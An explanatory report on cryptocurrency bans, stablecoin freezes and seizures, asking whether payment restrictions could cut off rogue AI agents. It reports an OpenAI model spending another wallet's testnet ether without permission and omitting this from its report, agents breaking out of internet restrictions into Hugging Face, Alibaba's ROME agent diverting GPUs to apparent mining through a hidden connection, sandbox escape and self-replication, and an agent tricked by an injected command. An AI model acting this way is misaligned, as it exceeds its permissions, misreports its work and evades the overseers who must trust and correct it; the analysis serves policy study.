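# Cryptocurrency bans and network-level payment restrictions: what they stop, what they cost, and whether they could cut off rogue AI agents

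## How a cryptocurrency payment works and where it can be stopped

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can hold and send over the internet without a bank keeping the accounts. The two largest networks, Bitcoin and Ethereum, are permissionless, which means that anyone with a cryptographic key can use them without an account or an operator's approval. Governments have tried to stop payments on these networks for several reasons, including fraud, money laundering and capital flight. Some have outlawed trading or mining, others have told banks and exchanges not to handle cryptocurrency, and others have targeted the computers that relay and record transfers.

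A newer reason concerns rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them. Money would let such an agent rent computers and hire help. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that cryptocurrency would make the agent harder to stop, because no bank could freeze its account or reverse its payments. If a rogue agent held money that no court could seize, could a state cut off the payment system itself, and at what cost? The evidence comes from measures against human traders, savers and criminals, and interpreting it requires knowing how an ordinary payment travels.

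### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a worker wants to send $200 to her brother abroad. She begins at a ramp, a service that exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency or the reverse. Most ramps are exchanges, companies that match buyers with sellers. She passes the identity check that financial firms must carry out (often called KYC), pays by bank transfer and receives tokens. For now the exchange holds the tokens, so she has a claim on the company, much as a depositor has a claim on a bank. She could also have bought tokens directly from another person by bank transfer, mobile money or cash, which is called peer-to-peer trading. Large buyers often use an over-the-counter broker, who trades with them privately instead of through an exchange's order book.

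Her choice of token affects who can interfere later. Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's currency, have no issuer. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually issued by a company that can freeze it at a given address. The best known are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, both pegged to the dollar.

She then moves the tokens to a self-hosted wallet, a program or device that holds her private key. A formula turns this key, a very large secret number, into a public key and then into an address, a string of characters that works like an account number. Working backward from the address to the private key is practically impossible, so she can publish the address without revealing the key. The tokens are entries in a shared ledger, the blockchain, and anyone who has the private key can move them. A court can order her to hand over the key. If she refuses, or if nobody knows who she is, the court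 has no institution to turn to for bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet.

Her wallet writes a message with her brother's address and the amount, and signs it with her private key. Anyone can check from the signature that the holder of the key approved exactly this message. The wallet sends it to a few nodes, the computers that run the network's software and keep copies of the ledger. Each node checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent the coins, then passes the message to its neighbours, all without needing a name. Within seconds the payment spreads across the network and joins the pool of waiting transactions, often called the mempool.

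The payment leaves the pool when someone places it in a block, a batch of transactions added to the end of the ledger. On Bitcoin, miners race to solve a computational puzzle, and about every ten minutes a winner adds a block and collects new coins and fees. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the hash rate, the total computing power that miners apply. Ethereum instead uses validators, who put up ether as a deposit. Every twelve seconds the software picks one of them to propose a block. In most cases, a specialist block builder has assembled that block and an intermediary called a relay has passed it on. Each block carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old payment without disturbing every later block. Marino and Juels treat this permanence as one of the main dangers of giving agents access to cryptocurrency, though they acknowledge that Ethereum has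 been rolled back at least once.

The brother can now spend the tokens with anyone who accepts them or sell them at a ramp in his own country. Either sibling could also have used a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins and pays them out so that an observer cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Bridges and swap services take a coin on one blockchain and give out a coin on another. Companies run some of these services, while others are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and pay out coins automatically and that even their developers usually cannot delete.

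### Who can see the payment, and who can refuse it

A state that wants to stop the $200 has to work through somebody on this path.

| Actor | What the actor can see | What the actor can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of its token on public blockchains, by address and amount; seldom a name | Movement of its token from a given address |
| Exchange | The customer's identity, bank details and withdrawal addresses | Accounts, trades and withdrawals |
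| Bank or mobile-money company | A named customer's transfer to an exchange or to a private person | The transfer, or the account itself |
| Peer-to-peer trader or broker | The other party's payment details, or only a person with cash | The sale |
| Bitcoin miner or Ethereum validator | Addresses, amounts and fees of waiting transactions | A place in the blocks that it produces |
| Block builder or relay | The same, for Ethereum | A place in the blocks that it assembles or passes on |
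| Internet provider | Which machines a customer's computer contacts, and the kind of traffic if it is unencrypted | The connection |

Some of these refusals are much harder to get around than others. An issuer's refusal is nearly final for its own token, because nobody else runs that token, but the issuer cannot block other coins. After hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, issuers froze roughly $2.67 billion in stablecoins but could not freeze some $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.

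A single miner's refusal, by contrast, only delays a payment. If miners with a share *f* of the hash rate leave the payment out and the rest accept it, it waits an average of 1/(1 − *f*) blocks, provided its fee is high enough. That is two blocks, or about twenty minutes, if half the hash rate refuses, and ten blocks, or about an hour and forty minutes, if nine tenths refuses. To stop the payment for good, miners with most of the hash rate would also have to reject every block that contains it. Marino and Juels put the threshold at a majority of a blockchain's nodes, but on Bitcoin it is a majority of computing power.

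Banks and exchanges see the most about a payment because they know their customers' names, so most regulation relies on them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants exchanges to collect and pass on the identities of sender and recipient. In its July 2026 survey, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions had passed such a rule, but 55 of the 91 had not yet issued findings or taken supervisory or enforcement action under it. Exchanges can also be misled about whose trades they are handling. FATF describes offshore exchanges that pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then route other people's trades through those accounts. Banks can likewise miss peer-to-peer trades, because the payment for the tokens can look like any other transfer between two people.

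Services that run as smart contracts may have no operator for a regulator to instruct. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions on decentralised finance (trading and lending through such contracts), 132 had not identified any arrangement on their territory that counted as a regulated provider, and only two had licensed or registered one. FATF lists other measures that regulators have used against foreign platforms: public warnings, removal from app stores, loss of access to domestic banks and criminal prosecution.

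### Seizures, restrictions and prohibitions

A targeted seizure freezes or confiscates particular funds tied to a named person, address or crime. Investigators must identify the target, and whoever controls the funds must comply. A restriction on intermediaries bars banks, exchanges or other firms from providing certain services to their customers, whether innocent or guilty. A blanket prohibition forbids a whole class of cryptocurrency activity, whoever carries it out. The state then no longer has to identify which payments are criminal, but the ban also applies to people who make the same kind of payment for ordinary reasons.

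Bans also differ in whether they cover possession or only services. The Law Library of Congress (2021) calls a ban "implicit" if it bars financial institutions from dealing in cryptocurrency or serving those who do, or if it bars exchanges. An "absolute" ban makes it a crime to hold or transact in cryptocurrency, according to Liu in *LOC Report Shows The Number of Countries Banning Crypto Has Doubled*. A services ban has relatively few targets, many of them companies with offices and bank accounts, but people who already have tokens may keep them and send them to each other. A possession ban covers those people too, though a key stored on a phone is very hard to find. The threat of prison would not deter a rogue AI agent under either kind of ban, but it might deter people who would otherwise trade with one.

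Actual laws do not fit neatly into these categories. In 2017, Iraq's central bank barred banks, financial institutions and currency traders from dealing in cryptocurrency, according to Kurdistan24's *KRG Interior Ministry Bans Cryptocurrency Trading, Warns of Legal Action*. It later had banks and payment providers block cards and digital wallets for such trades. The Kurdistan Region's interior ministry then banned citizens and companies from all cryptocurrency transactions. Liu lists Iraq among the absolute bans of 2021, although the national rule that Kurdistan24 describes applied to intermediaries at the time.

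It is also unclear whether China bans owning cryptocurrency. China closed its exchanges in 2017 and banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and Shin, in *What's behind China’s cryptocurrency ban?*, interprets the 2021 ban as covering ownership too. But Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* lists the activities that are illegal under a later joint notice by the central bank and eight departments: trading, token issuance, brokerage, financial products, mining, and making and selling mining equipment. The list does not include holding coins.

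Russia appears to be moving towards the reverse of a services ban. A law that took effect in September 2026 allows trading through supervised intermediaries. Mediafax's *Cea mai mare țară din lume interzice tranzacțiile cu criptomonede* reports that direct trades between individuals will be illegal from July 2027, and that the central bank has also barred transfers to self-hosted wallets. It relies on the outlet NEXTA for the bank's position. If this account is right, Russians will be allowed to trade only through companies that the state can monitor.

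### How many countries have a ban

FATF's 2026 survey is the broadest recent count of how jurisdictions treat cryptocurrency. Of the 144 that described their approach, 95 permit cryptocurrency and its service providers, 12 prohibit them in part, 21 prohibit them fully and 16 have not decided. Partial prohibitions often ban payments in cryptocurrency but allow investment in it under controls. Some states also limit mining, custody or privacy coins, which hide senders, recipients or amounts. Jurisdictions reported their own policies, and 58 of the 205 in FATF's network did not return the survey.

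FATF reports a steady increase in prohibition, from 11% of respondents in 2023 to 20% in 2025 and 23% in 2026. But 33 jurisdictions had prohibitions in both 2025 and 2026, and the percentage rose between those years because fewer jurisdictions answered. Full prohibitions rose from 17 to 21 over the same period, while partial ones fell from 16 to 12.

The Atlantic Council's *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* covers fewer countries and defines its categories differently. Its July 2025 edition listed cryptocurrency as legal in 45 of 75 countries, partly banned in 20 and generally banned in 10. Axios (2024) reported that the figures a year earlier were 33, 17 and 10 out of 60, so the number of general bans stayed the same while the tracker's coverage grew.

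Neither count separates bans on possession from bans on services. The Law Library's survey did, but it is five years old and the press reported it inconsistently. Fortune (2022) listed 42 countries with implicit bans, including Algeria and Bangladesh, while Liu lists both under absolute bans.

It is also unclear how many prohibitions are enforced. FATF says in its key findings that prohibiting jurisdictions have made no progress in acting against illegal providers. But detailed figures in the same report show that 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with full prohibitions had taken supervisory or enforcement action, compared with 9 of 17 the year before. The detailed figures are the better guide to whether governments are acting, but they do not show how much each one did.

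### Three tests of a ban

The following chapters assess each measure by how much activity fell, how much of that drop was displacement (movement to another place, service or method), and who else was harmed.

In a hypothetical country, residents trade $100 million a month on local exchanges. The government bans the exchanges, and visible trade drops to $10 million a month, while $60 million a month moves to brokers, foreign platforms and peer-to-peer trading. Official figures show a fall of 90%, but total activity has fallen by 30%, from $100 million to $70 million, because two thirds of the trade that left the exchanges has moved elsewhere. If *A* is activity before the ban, *V* is what remains in the banned channel and *M* is what has moved, the real fall is (*A* − *V* − *M*)/*A* and the displaced share is *M*/(*A* − *V*). Trading also tends to shrink when the price of bitcoin falls, so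 a fair estimate of a ban's effect needs a comparison with similar countries that imposed no ban.

Officials sometimes restrict cryptocurrency because they expect people to use it to avoid other controls. Russia has barred people and companies from the United States, the European Union and other "unfriendly" countries from buying cryptocurrency through Russian intermediaries between 1 December 2026 and 31 May 2027. Vladimir Chistyukhin, a first deputy governor of the central bank, said people would use any instrument not covered by the existing capital controls to get around them, according to *Rusija uvodi novu zabranu za državljane "neprijateljskih zemalja"* in the Serbian outlet Novosti. Under the same rule, foreigners employed in Russia may still buy cryptocurrency up to the amount of the salary paid into their Russian accounts.

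Harm to others includes closed bank accounts, more expensive remittances and lost jobs at mining sites, and these cannot be added up into a single number. Some of this harm is easier to find than hidden trade because people who lose an account have reason to complain, although those who broke the ban to avoid the loss have a motive to stay silent.

The average fall in activity after a ban is an imperfect guide to how well the ban would stop a rogue AI agent, because casual users give up first. A ban could drive away most of a country's traders and still leave a route open for the few who will pay more, wait longer and take greater risks. An agent that depended on the money might behave like those few.

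*M* is the hard one to observe because public ledgers record addresses and amounts, not countries, and a broker paid in cash files no report. FATF tried to measure transfers between self-hosted wallets but could not give definitive figures because the data companies' numbers disagreed too widely. In its 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such transfers a high risk, yet only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on them. Estimates for single countries can be just as imprecise. Shin cites a figure from the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than $50 billion in cryptocurrency leaving East Asian accounts in 2019 and 2020. Chainalysis had no definitive figure for how much of this was capital flight from China, but offered $50 billion as a possible upper limit.

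Comparisons across countries have a different bias. The Atlantic Council found only a weak correlation between strict rules and low use, and concluded that bans are generally ineffective. But it chose its 75 countries from the G20 and from those with the highest rates of cryptocurrency use, so a country outside the G20 where a ban had worked would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

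## How AI agents hold, earn and spend cryptocurrency

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. It cannot open a bank account in its own name, because banks ask for an identity document or company papers that lead back to a person. A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a private key, which a program can generate in a fraction of a second. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce between agents on blockchains, therefore says that agents cannot overcome the barriers of conventional finance.

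Identity checks are impossible to pass only for an agent acting alone. Marino and Juels list products from card networks and payment companies that let an agent buy things through its user's account. The user remains the bank's customer, and either the user or the bank can cut the agent off. A rogue agent would need a person willing to lend it an account, or a false identity good enough to pass the checks.

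The law is unclear about who is responsible for an agent's payments. Identity-check rules assume a human account holder, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell. The "customer" could be whoever deployed the agent or the company that supplied the model. *SoK* says existing FATF guidance arguably makes a third party responsible, the company that runs the agents' infrastructure. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm establishes who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it, how much it may spend and how to revoke its authority. A rogue agent could not honestly name anyone who accepts responsibility for it.

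But nobody has to carry out such checks when one self-hosted wallet pays another. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) cite American guidance from 2013 that counts exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters but exempts ordinary users. They write that it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue if no human directs an agent's transactions.

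### What a persistent agent would have to buy

To keep running without the people who deployed it, an AI agent would need computing power above all. If it had a copy of its own model, it could rent machines powerful enough to run it. Otherwise, it would have to pay a company for each request to the company's model, and the company could refuse to serve it. The agent would also need hosting, meaning storage for its files and keys and a network connection. It might also have to hire people for jobs that require a person, such as signing a lease or repairing a machine.

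*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines whether an AI agent could sustain two loops. In the economic loop, the agent earns money and spends it on its own operation. In the replication loop, it buys resources for copies of itself. Both loops rely on the agent paying directly in cryptocurrency. Some providers of model access and some cloud services already accept it, so an agent that has cryptocurrency may not need an exchange.

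Agents' ability to pay hosts directly in cryptocurrency would weaken a ban on exchanges, though perhaps less than it seems. A host that accepts cryptocurrency may still ask who its customer is, and it can close an account however the customer pays. Most hosts also owe wages and electricity bills in ordinary money, so they have to sell some of their tokens through an exchange or similar service. Closing those services would not block the agent's payment, but would give the host a reason to stop accepting tokens.

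### Why cryptocurrency might make an agent more dangerous

Marino and Juels trace the danger to four properties of cryptocurrency: sovereignty (freedom from control by banks and governments), permanence, pseudonymity and support for trustless transactions. In a trustless transaction, a smart contract makes the payment automatically, so the buyer and seller don't need to trust each other.

In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep taking victims' money even after someone shuts the agent down. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or to tell how many similar schemes other agents are running. The agent can then offer the proceeds as an automatic reward for another crime, and whoever collects it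 need not know that a program is paying. Marino and Juels conclude that the mere ability to use cryptocurrency should count as a "dangerous capability", the term evaluators use for abilities that suggest a model could cause great harm.

They anticipate the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They answer that agents differ from human criminals because agents can operate in large numbers, make errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. These differences are a good reason to expect more harm, but a weaker reason to call the harm new in kind. A state would have to fight an agent's pyramid scheme with much the same tools as a human's.

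Allen and colleagues report that the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, because agents need a predictable unit of account. Issuers can freeze stablecoins, so an agent that holds them has less sovereignty over its money than one that holds bitcoin. An agent could hold bitcoin or ether instead, but its bills are usually priced in ordinary money, so how much it could pay would change with the exchange rate.

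Automatic payment also has limits. A smart contract can check that tokens have moved, but it cannot check on its own whether a rented server is running or a hired person has done the work. That requires an oracle, a service that brings outside information onto the blockchain. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can confirm where information came from, but not that it is true. An agent buying services in the physical world would therefore still have to trust somebody.

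### Agents that nobody can shut down

Allen and colleagues wrote their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a multi-university research group. They use "unstoppable autonomous agents" to mean agents that nobody can shut down and that may also control wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could deploy such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and copy itself. Juels co-edited the survey, so it does not independently confirm the argument he made with Marino.

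The survey distinguishes between a model copying itself on the machine it runs on and copying itself to somebody else's. It cites Pan and colleagues, who found that existing models could already create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. The models that Black and colleagues tested could not yet spread to outside infrastructure. They succeeded at many of the component tasks, including setting up servers at cloud providers and writing self-spreading programs, but they had particular trouble with identity verification and could not complete the whole sequence.

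This obstacle is useful to governments because they can require more hosts to check identities. But the survey repeats Black and colleagues' result without new tests, so it may not hold for models newer than the ones they used. Allen and colleagues also cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the growth is speeding up.

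In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got round their internet restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). They used exposed login credentials and security flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. They faced no identity check because they were not trying to become customers. Although the incident was not a test of replication, it shows that Black and colleagues' finding is better evidence about agents that rent servers than about agents that break into them.

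### Payments that owners have authorised

Many people give agents wallets on purpose. The exchange Coinbase and others publish software kits that developers can use to let an agent hold tokens, pay for services and deploy smart contracts. One attraction is that agents can make very small purchases. Web standards have long included a code, 402 "Payment Required", for pages that a browser would pay for on the spot. Allen and colleagues explain that such payments never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can decide quickly under a spending policy that its owner sets once.

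The payment standard x402 revives the idea of charging for web requests. A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays, usually in stablecoins, to receive the page or data. A consortium of payment companies has introduced a rival, the Agent Payments Protocol, which also covers stablecoins. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets their owners charge the automated crawlers that collect pages for AI companies.

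AI agents still appear to make little real use of cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues conclude that it lacks significant traction in payments generally, and they urge its supporters to measure its benefits for agents instead of only demonstrating that agents can use it. If they are right, a ban on agent payments today would interrupt pilot projects more than established trade, though it would disrupt more trade as adoption grew.

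Early users have lost money. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had slipped it a malicious command. Neither agent was rogue, but a rogue agent would face the same risks of error and theft, and it could not ask a court to get its money back.

### Money from backers, from work and from theft

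The easiest way for an agent to get money is for a person to give it some. The best-known example is Terminal of Truths, an agent that received a wallet containing a novelty token called GOAT. The agent promoted the token to buyers, which helped raise the value of its holding above $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. A court can order a person who funds an agent to stop, if investigators can find them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that a developer who keeps several agents' money in a shared pool can hinder them by withdrawing it.

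An agent might instead earn money by trading, betting on prediction markets, issuing tokens or selling services. Researchers have built and tested trading agents, but trading profits make an agent self-supporting only if they cover its running costs. Customers may stop paying an agent if they learn who they are paying or if a government forbids it, whereas trading through a smart contract does not depend on customers.

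An AI agent that steals cryptocurrency needs neither a backer nor a customer. The closest documented case involved test tokens. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype cryptocurrency trading application. The task required it to publish smart contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers test Ethereum software using ether that has no value outside testing. Publishing a contract there still requires a fee. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission to spend from an account the model found on its own.

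The model first tried and failed to get free test ether from services that hand it out to developers. It then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which are lists of words that a wallet program can use to recreate its private keys. One address held enough ether. The model's logged reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, includes the question of whether using the funds was ethical, followed by the conclusion that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. The model used the wallet's key to publish the contract. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, no ether went to another wallet, and the account lost only the network fees.

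The model then reported that it had finished the task but did not mention whose funds it had spent. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September while auditing earlier runs, and The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in mid-October. Engadget describes the omission as hiding the act. OpenAI's report, as quoted in the press, states only that the final response "did not disclose" the spending, which leaves open whether the model meant to conceal it.

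The model took nothing of market value, broke into no wallet whose key was secret, and spent the tokens on its assigned task, not on keeping itself running, so headlines about robbery are misleading about the incident's scale. OpenAI concluded more narrowly that a model can substitute its own judgment about harm for the owner's permission. It is also worrying that the company took three months to notice the payment despite having complete logs on the model, because a thief with real ether could have moved it many times in that period.

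### Computing power that nobody pays for

Computing power is the main thing an agent would buy, and an agent that steals it may need no money at all. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case that comes close to this. The team was training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

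The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and the developers found that the traffic coincided with training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had initiated those steps, although no one had prompted it to mine cryptocurrency and its tasks did not require mining. The agent had also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The developers called these acts "instrumental side effects" of training and added safety examples to the training data in response.

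Later accounts differ from the developers' on some points. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened the hidden connection in order to mine, whereas *Let It Flow* reports the connection and the mining as separate observations. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes attempted mining, but the developers wrote that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training and raised their costs. The developers' account does not identify a coin or wallet, or report any earnings or spending by the agent. It is based on the team's own logs, and neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's request for comment.

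So ROME is evidence that a model in training can misuse the machines it runs on, but not that an agent has supported itself by mining. Mining would have turned stolen computing power into money, and a payment system is involved only in that conversion. An agent that used the stolen processors to run itself could do so without converting anything into money, so freezing tokens or closing exchanges would not affect it. Its survival would depend on whether the owner of the machines detected the misuse, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did in ROME's case.

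## Freezing and seizing particular funds

Freezing or confiscating one target's money is the least disruptive measure a state can take, because everyone else can still make payments. Whether it works depends largely on which token the target holds and who has the keys.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin such as USDT is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When someone sends tokens, the contract subtracts the amount from one balance and adds it to another. The contract also contains a blacklist that only the issuer can edit, and it rejects any transfer from an address on that list. The owner of a blacklisted address still has the private key and can sign messages with it, but can't send the tokens. The owner can still move any ether or other coins at the same address.

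A freeze takes effect once the issuer's instruction is included in a block. It applies to an address, not a person, so the issuer has to know the right address and act before the tokens leave it. A freeze does not return the money to a victim. Tether can later destroy the frozen tokens and issue the same amount to the rightful owner, but someone first has to determine who the owner is.

Bitcoin and ether have no such contract. The networks' own software records who holds them, and no company has a blacklist to edit.

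### Taking coins through a key or a custodian

Police need the private key to take bitcoin from a self-hosted wallet. In October 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had taken control of 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, from Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate whom it accused of running scam compounds. Chen had kept the coins in self-hosted wallets, and the authorities had obtained the keys, according to FXStreet's *US DOJ confiscates 127,000 Bitcoin, boosts government holdings above $36 billion*. Chen was reportedly still on the run, so police who have the key don't need to catch the owner. An AI agent would have to keep its key on some machine, and investigators who found the machine might find the key.

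Coins at an exchange are easier to freeze or seize because the exchange holds the keys and has to obey courts where it does business. The US Justice Department's July 2025 release *United States Unseals Civil Action Filed Against Approximately $2M in Digital Currency* describes a case against accounts at Tether and Binance. The department linked them to BuyCash, a money transfer business in Gaza that it accuses of financing Hamas. It used civil forfeiture, which is a lawsuit against the money itself. The government doesn't have to convict the owner, but it must prove that the law allows it to take the money. One of the accounts had reportedly received at least $4 million, about twice what the government was trying to keep.

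### The theft from Binance

The largest test of these powers began on 29 October 2026. Attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about twenty minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they had rehearsed for at least 36 hours. The attackers got into Binance's internal systems, at least partly through an engineer's laptop, and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no sign that a private key had leaked. The FBI blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement.

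Binance halted all withdrawals, and other companies began freezing tokens. Tether announced that it had frozen more than $1.57 billion in USDT, and Circle froze more than $800 million in USDC, according to IBTimes UK. Ripple and World Liberty Financial, a venture associated with the Trump family, also froze some of their own stablecoins, with World Liberty blocking about $27 million. TRM Labs put the total value of frozen stablecoins at $2.67 billion.

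Meanwhile, the attackers were trying to exchange their stablecoins for other assets. TRM Labs reported that they sold USDT to market makers, firms that continually buy and sell tokens, and borrowed ether against USDT on Aave, a lending market that runs on smart contracts. Both methods gave the attackers ether, which nobody could freeze, and left someone else with the risk that Tether would freeze the USDT. By 30 October they held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion.

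The race is easiest to measure on Tron, one of the blockchains that carry USDT. The attackers took about $628 million there, and Tether froze 378.7 million USDT, or roughly 60% of the value. They laundered about $242 million of the remaining $249 million within two days, according to the analyst SomaXBT, quoted by The Block. Fees, poor exchange rates and price changes cost them about $22 million, only about 9% of the amount they laundered.

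### Why the totals differ

Press reports put the frozen amount between $2.4 billion and $3 billion. Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) quotes both the lowest figure, from Sergej Kunz, a co-founder of the trading service 1inch, and the highest, from Binance. The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) gives the Justice Department's figure, and The Block gives a count by Elliptic, another analysis firm.

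| Who counted | Stolen | Frozen | What the frozen figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz | Not given | More than $2.4 billion | Stablecoins frozen by Tether and Circle |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | Stablecoins from four issuers, plus assets on the Arbitrum network |
| Justice Department | More than $6 billion | More than $2.7 billion | Assets frozen by American authorities and private companies |
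| Elliptic | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | Assets frozen or seized, 94% of them stablecoins |
| Binance | About $6.3 billion | About $3 billion | Frozen assets that had passed through wallets linked to the hackers |

Elliptic's 94% comes to about $2.68 billion in stablecoins, almost exactly TRM Labs' figure, so the two firms differ mainly on other assets. Binance uses a wider definition, which may include tokens that the hackers had already passed to someone else.

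On either firm's figures, the freezes covered between 42% and 44% of the stolen assets. A Justice Department official rounded this up to "about half", according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. Deutscher's figure of about 40% for the share held in stablecoins must be a little low, since issuers froze 42% and the attackers also sold some USDT. The issuers seem to have frozen the great majority of what they could.

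Estimates of how much nobody could freeze vary too. TRM's $2.4 billion covers only bitcoin and ether, while Elliptic's $3.25 billion also includes coins such as XRP. The attackers held 233 million XRP. Elliptic does not count about $330 million of its overall total as either frozen or unfreezable.

### Networks that can intervene

Ether has no issuer, but some of it is held on networks whose managers can freeze it. Arbitrum processes transactions separately from Ethereum and records the results there. Its Security Council, a committee that can change the network's software in an emergency, froze 8,426 of the stolen ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. The ether was worth about $19 million, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin that no one could freeze or seize. Such a committee can act only on its own network, so a thief who knows about it can move the funds to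 another network.

The validators of BNB Chain, a blockchain that Binance launched, went further in 2022. After a hack of about $600 million, they halted the whole chain, which kept the attacker from getting most of the money out, according to Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack*. Validators don't need a list of addresses to halt a chain, but doing so stops everyone's payments.

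Freezing stolen USDT in a lending market involves a similar choice, because a lending pool holds many customers' deposits at one address, and freezing that address would freeze all of them. The people who govern a lending market can often pause it, but then innocent depositors cannot withdraw either. Lending may have mattered less in this case than early reports suggested. TRM Labs wrote that a wallet with 300 million USDT had begun supplying it to JustLend, a lending market on Tron. The Block checked the ledger and found that the wallet had lent only 10,000 USDT and had swapped about 234 million for Tron's own currency.

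### The FBI's request and THORChain

On 31 October, the FBI published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 Bitcoin addresses and one Solana address. It urged private companies and node operators to block transactions "with or derived from" the attackers' addresses. The request covered instant exchanges, services built on smart contracts and the operators of RPC nodes, the computers through which many wallets reach a blockchain. ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026) quotes the FBI's alert in full.

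The words "derived from" make this much harder than checking names on a list. A service has to trace where a customer's coins came from, perhaps through dozens of wallets and several blockchains, and decide how remote a connection still counts. The alert was also a request, without a court order.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) had already asked private companies for help after the theft that previously held the record. This time the FBI also named the operators of THORChain, a network of about 100 nodes that swaps coins between blockchains without identity checks. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called this "pretty extraordinary" in an interview for Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*.

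THORChain had refused a similar request a month earlier. In September, hackers took more than $380 million from the exchange Bitget, which asked THORChain to refuse service to the addresses involved. THORChain replied that it was decentralised and permissionless, and compared itself to Bitcoin and Ethereum. Protos reports that critics pointed to May, when THORChain's validators halted trading after somebody stole about $10 million from THORChain itself. THORChain answered that it had stopped all trading to protect the network and had never singled out the hacker. Halting all trading is different from blocking particular addresses, but the halt showed that the operators could act together when their own money was at risk.

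On the evening of 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, THORChain co-founder Chad Barraford wrote that all the information node operators had was already public, which he called ideal for investigators. He did not commit them to blocking anything. Earlier that day, however, a fault had stopped most of THORChain's connections from working for everyone, including the hackers. Ethereum had briefly replaced some of its most recent blocks, which led THORChain to refund one deposit of 10 ether twice and set off an emergency pause. On the afternoon of 1 November, trading was still down on 10 of THORChain's 13 connected blockchains.

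Barraford later argued that closing THORChain would hurt many ordinary users and "barely inconvenience" the criminals, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*. The pause partly supports him, because while THORChain was largely down, the hackers began swapping about $96 million in Solana's currency for bitcoin through another service, Relay. But they returned to THORChain, and by 26 November more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it, according to estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic. They presumably returned because the alternatives were smaller, more expensive or riskier.

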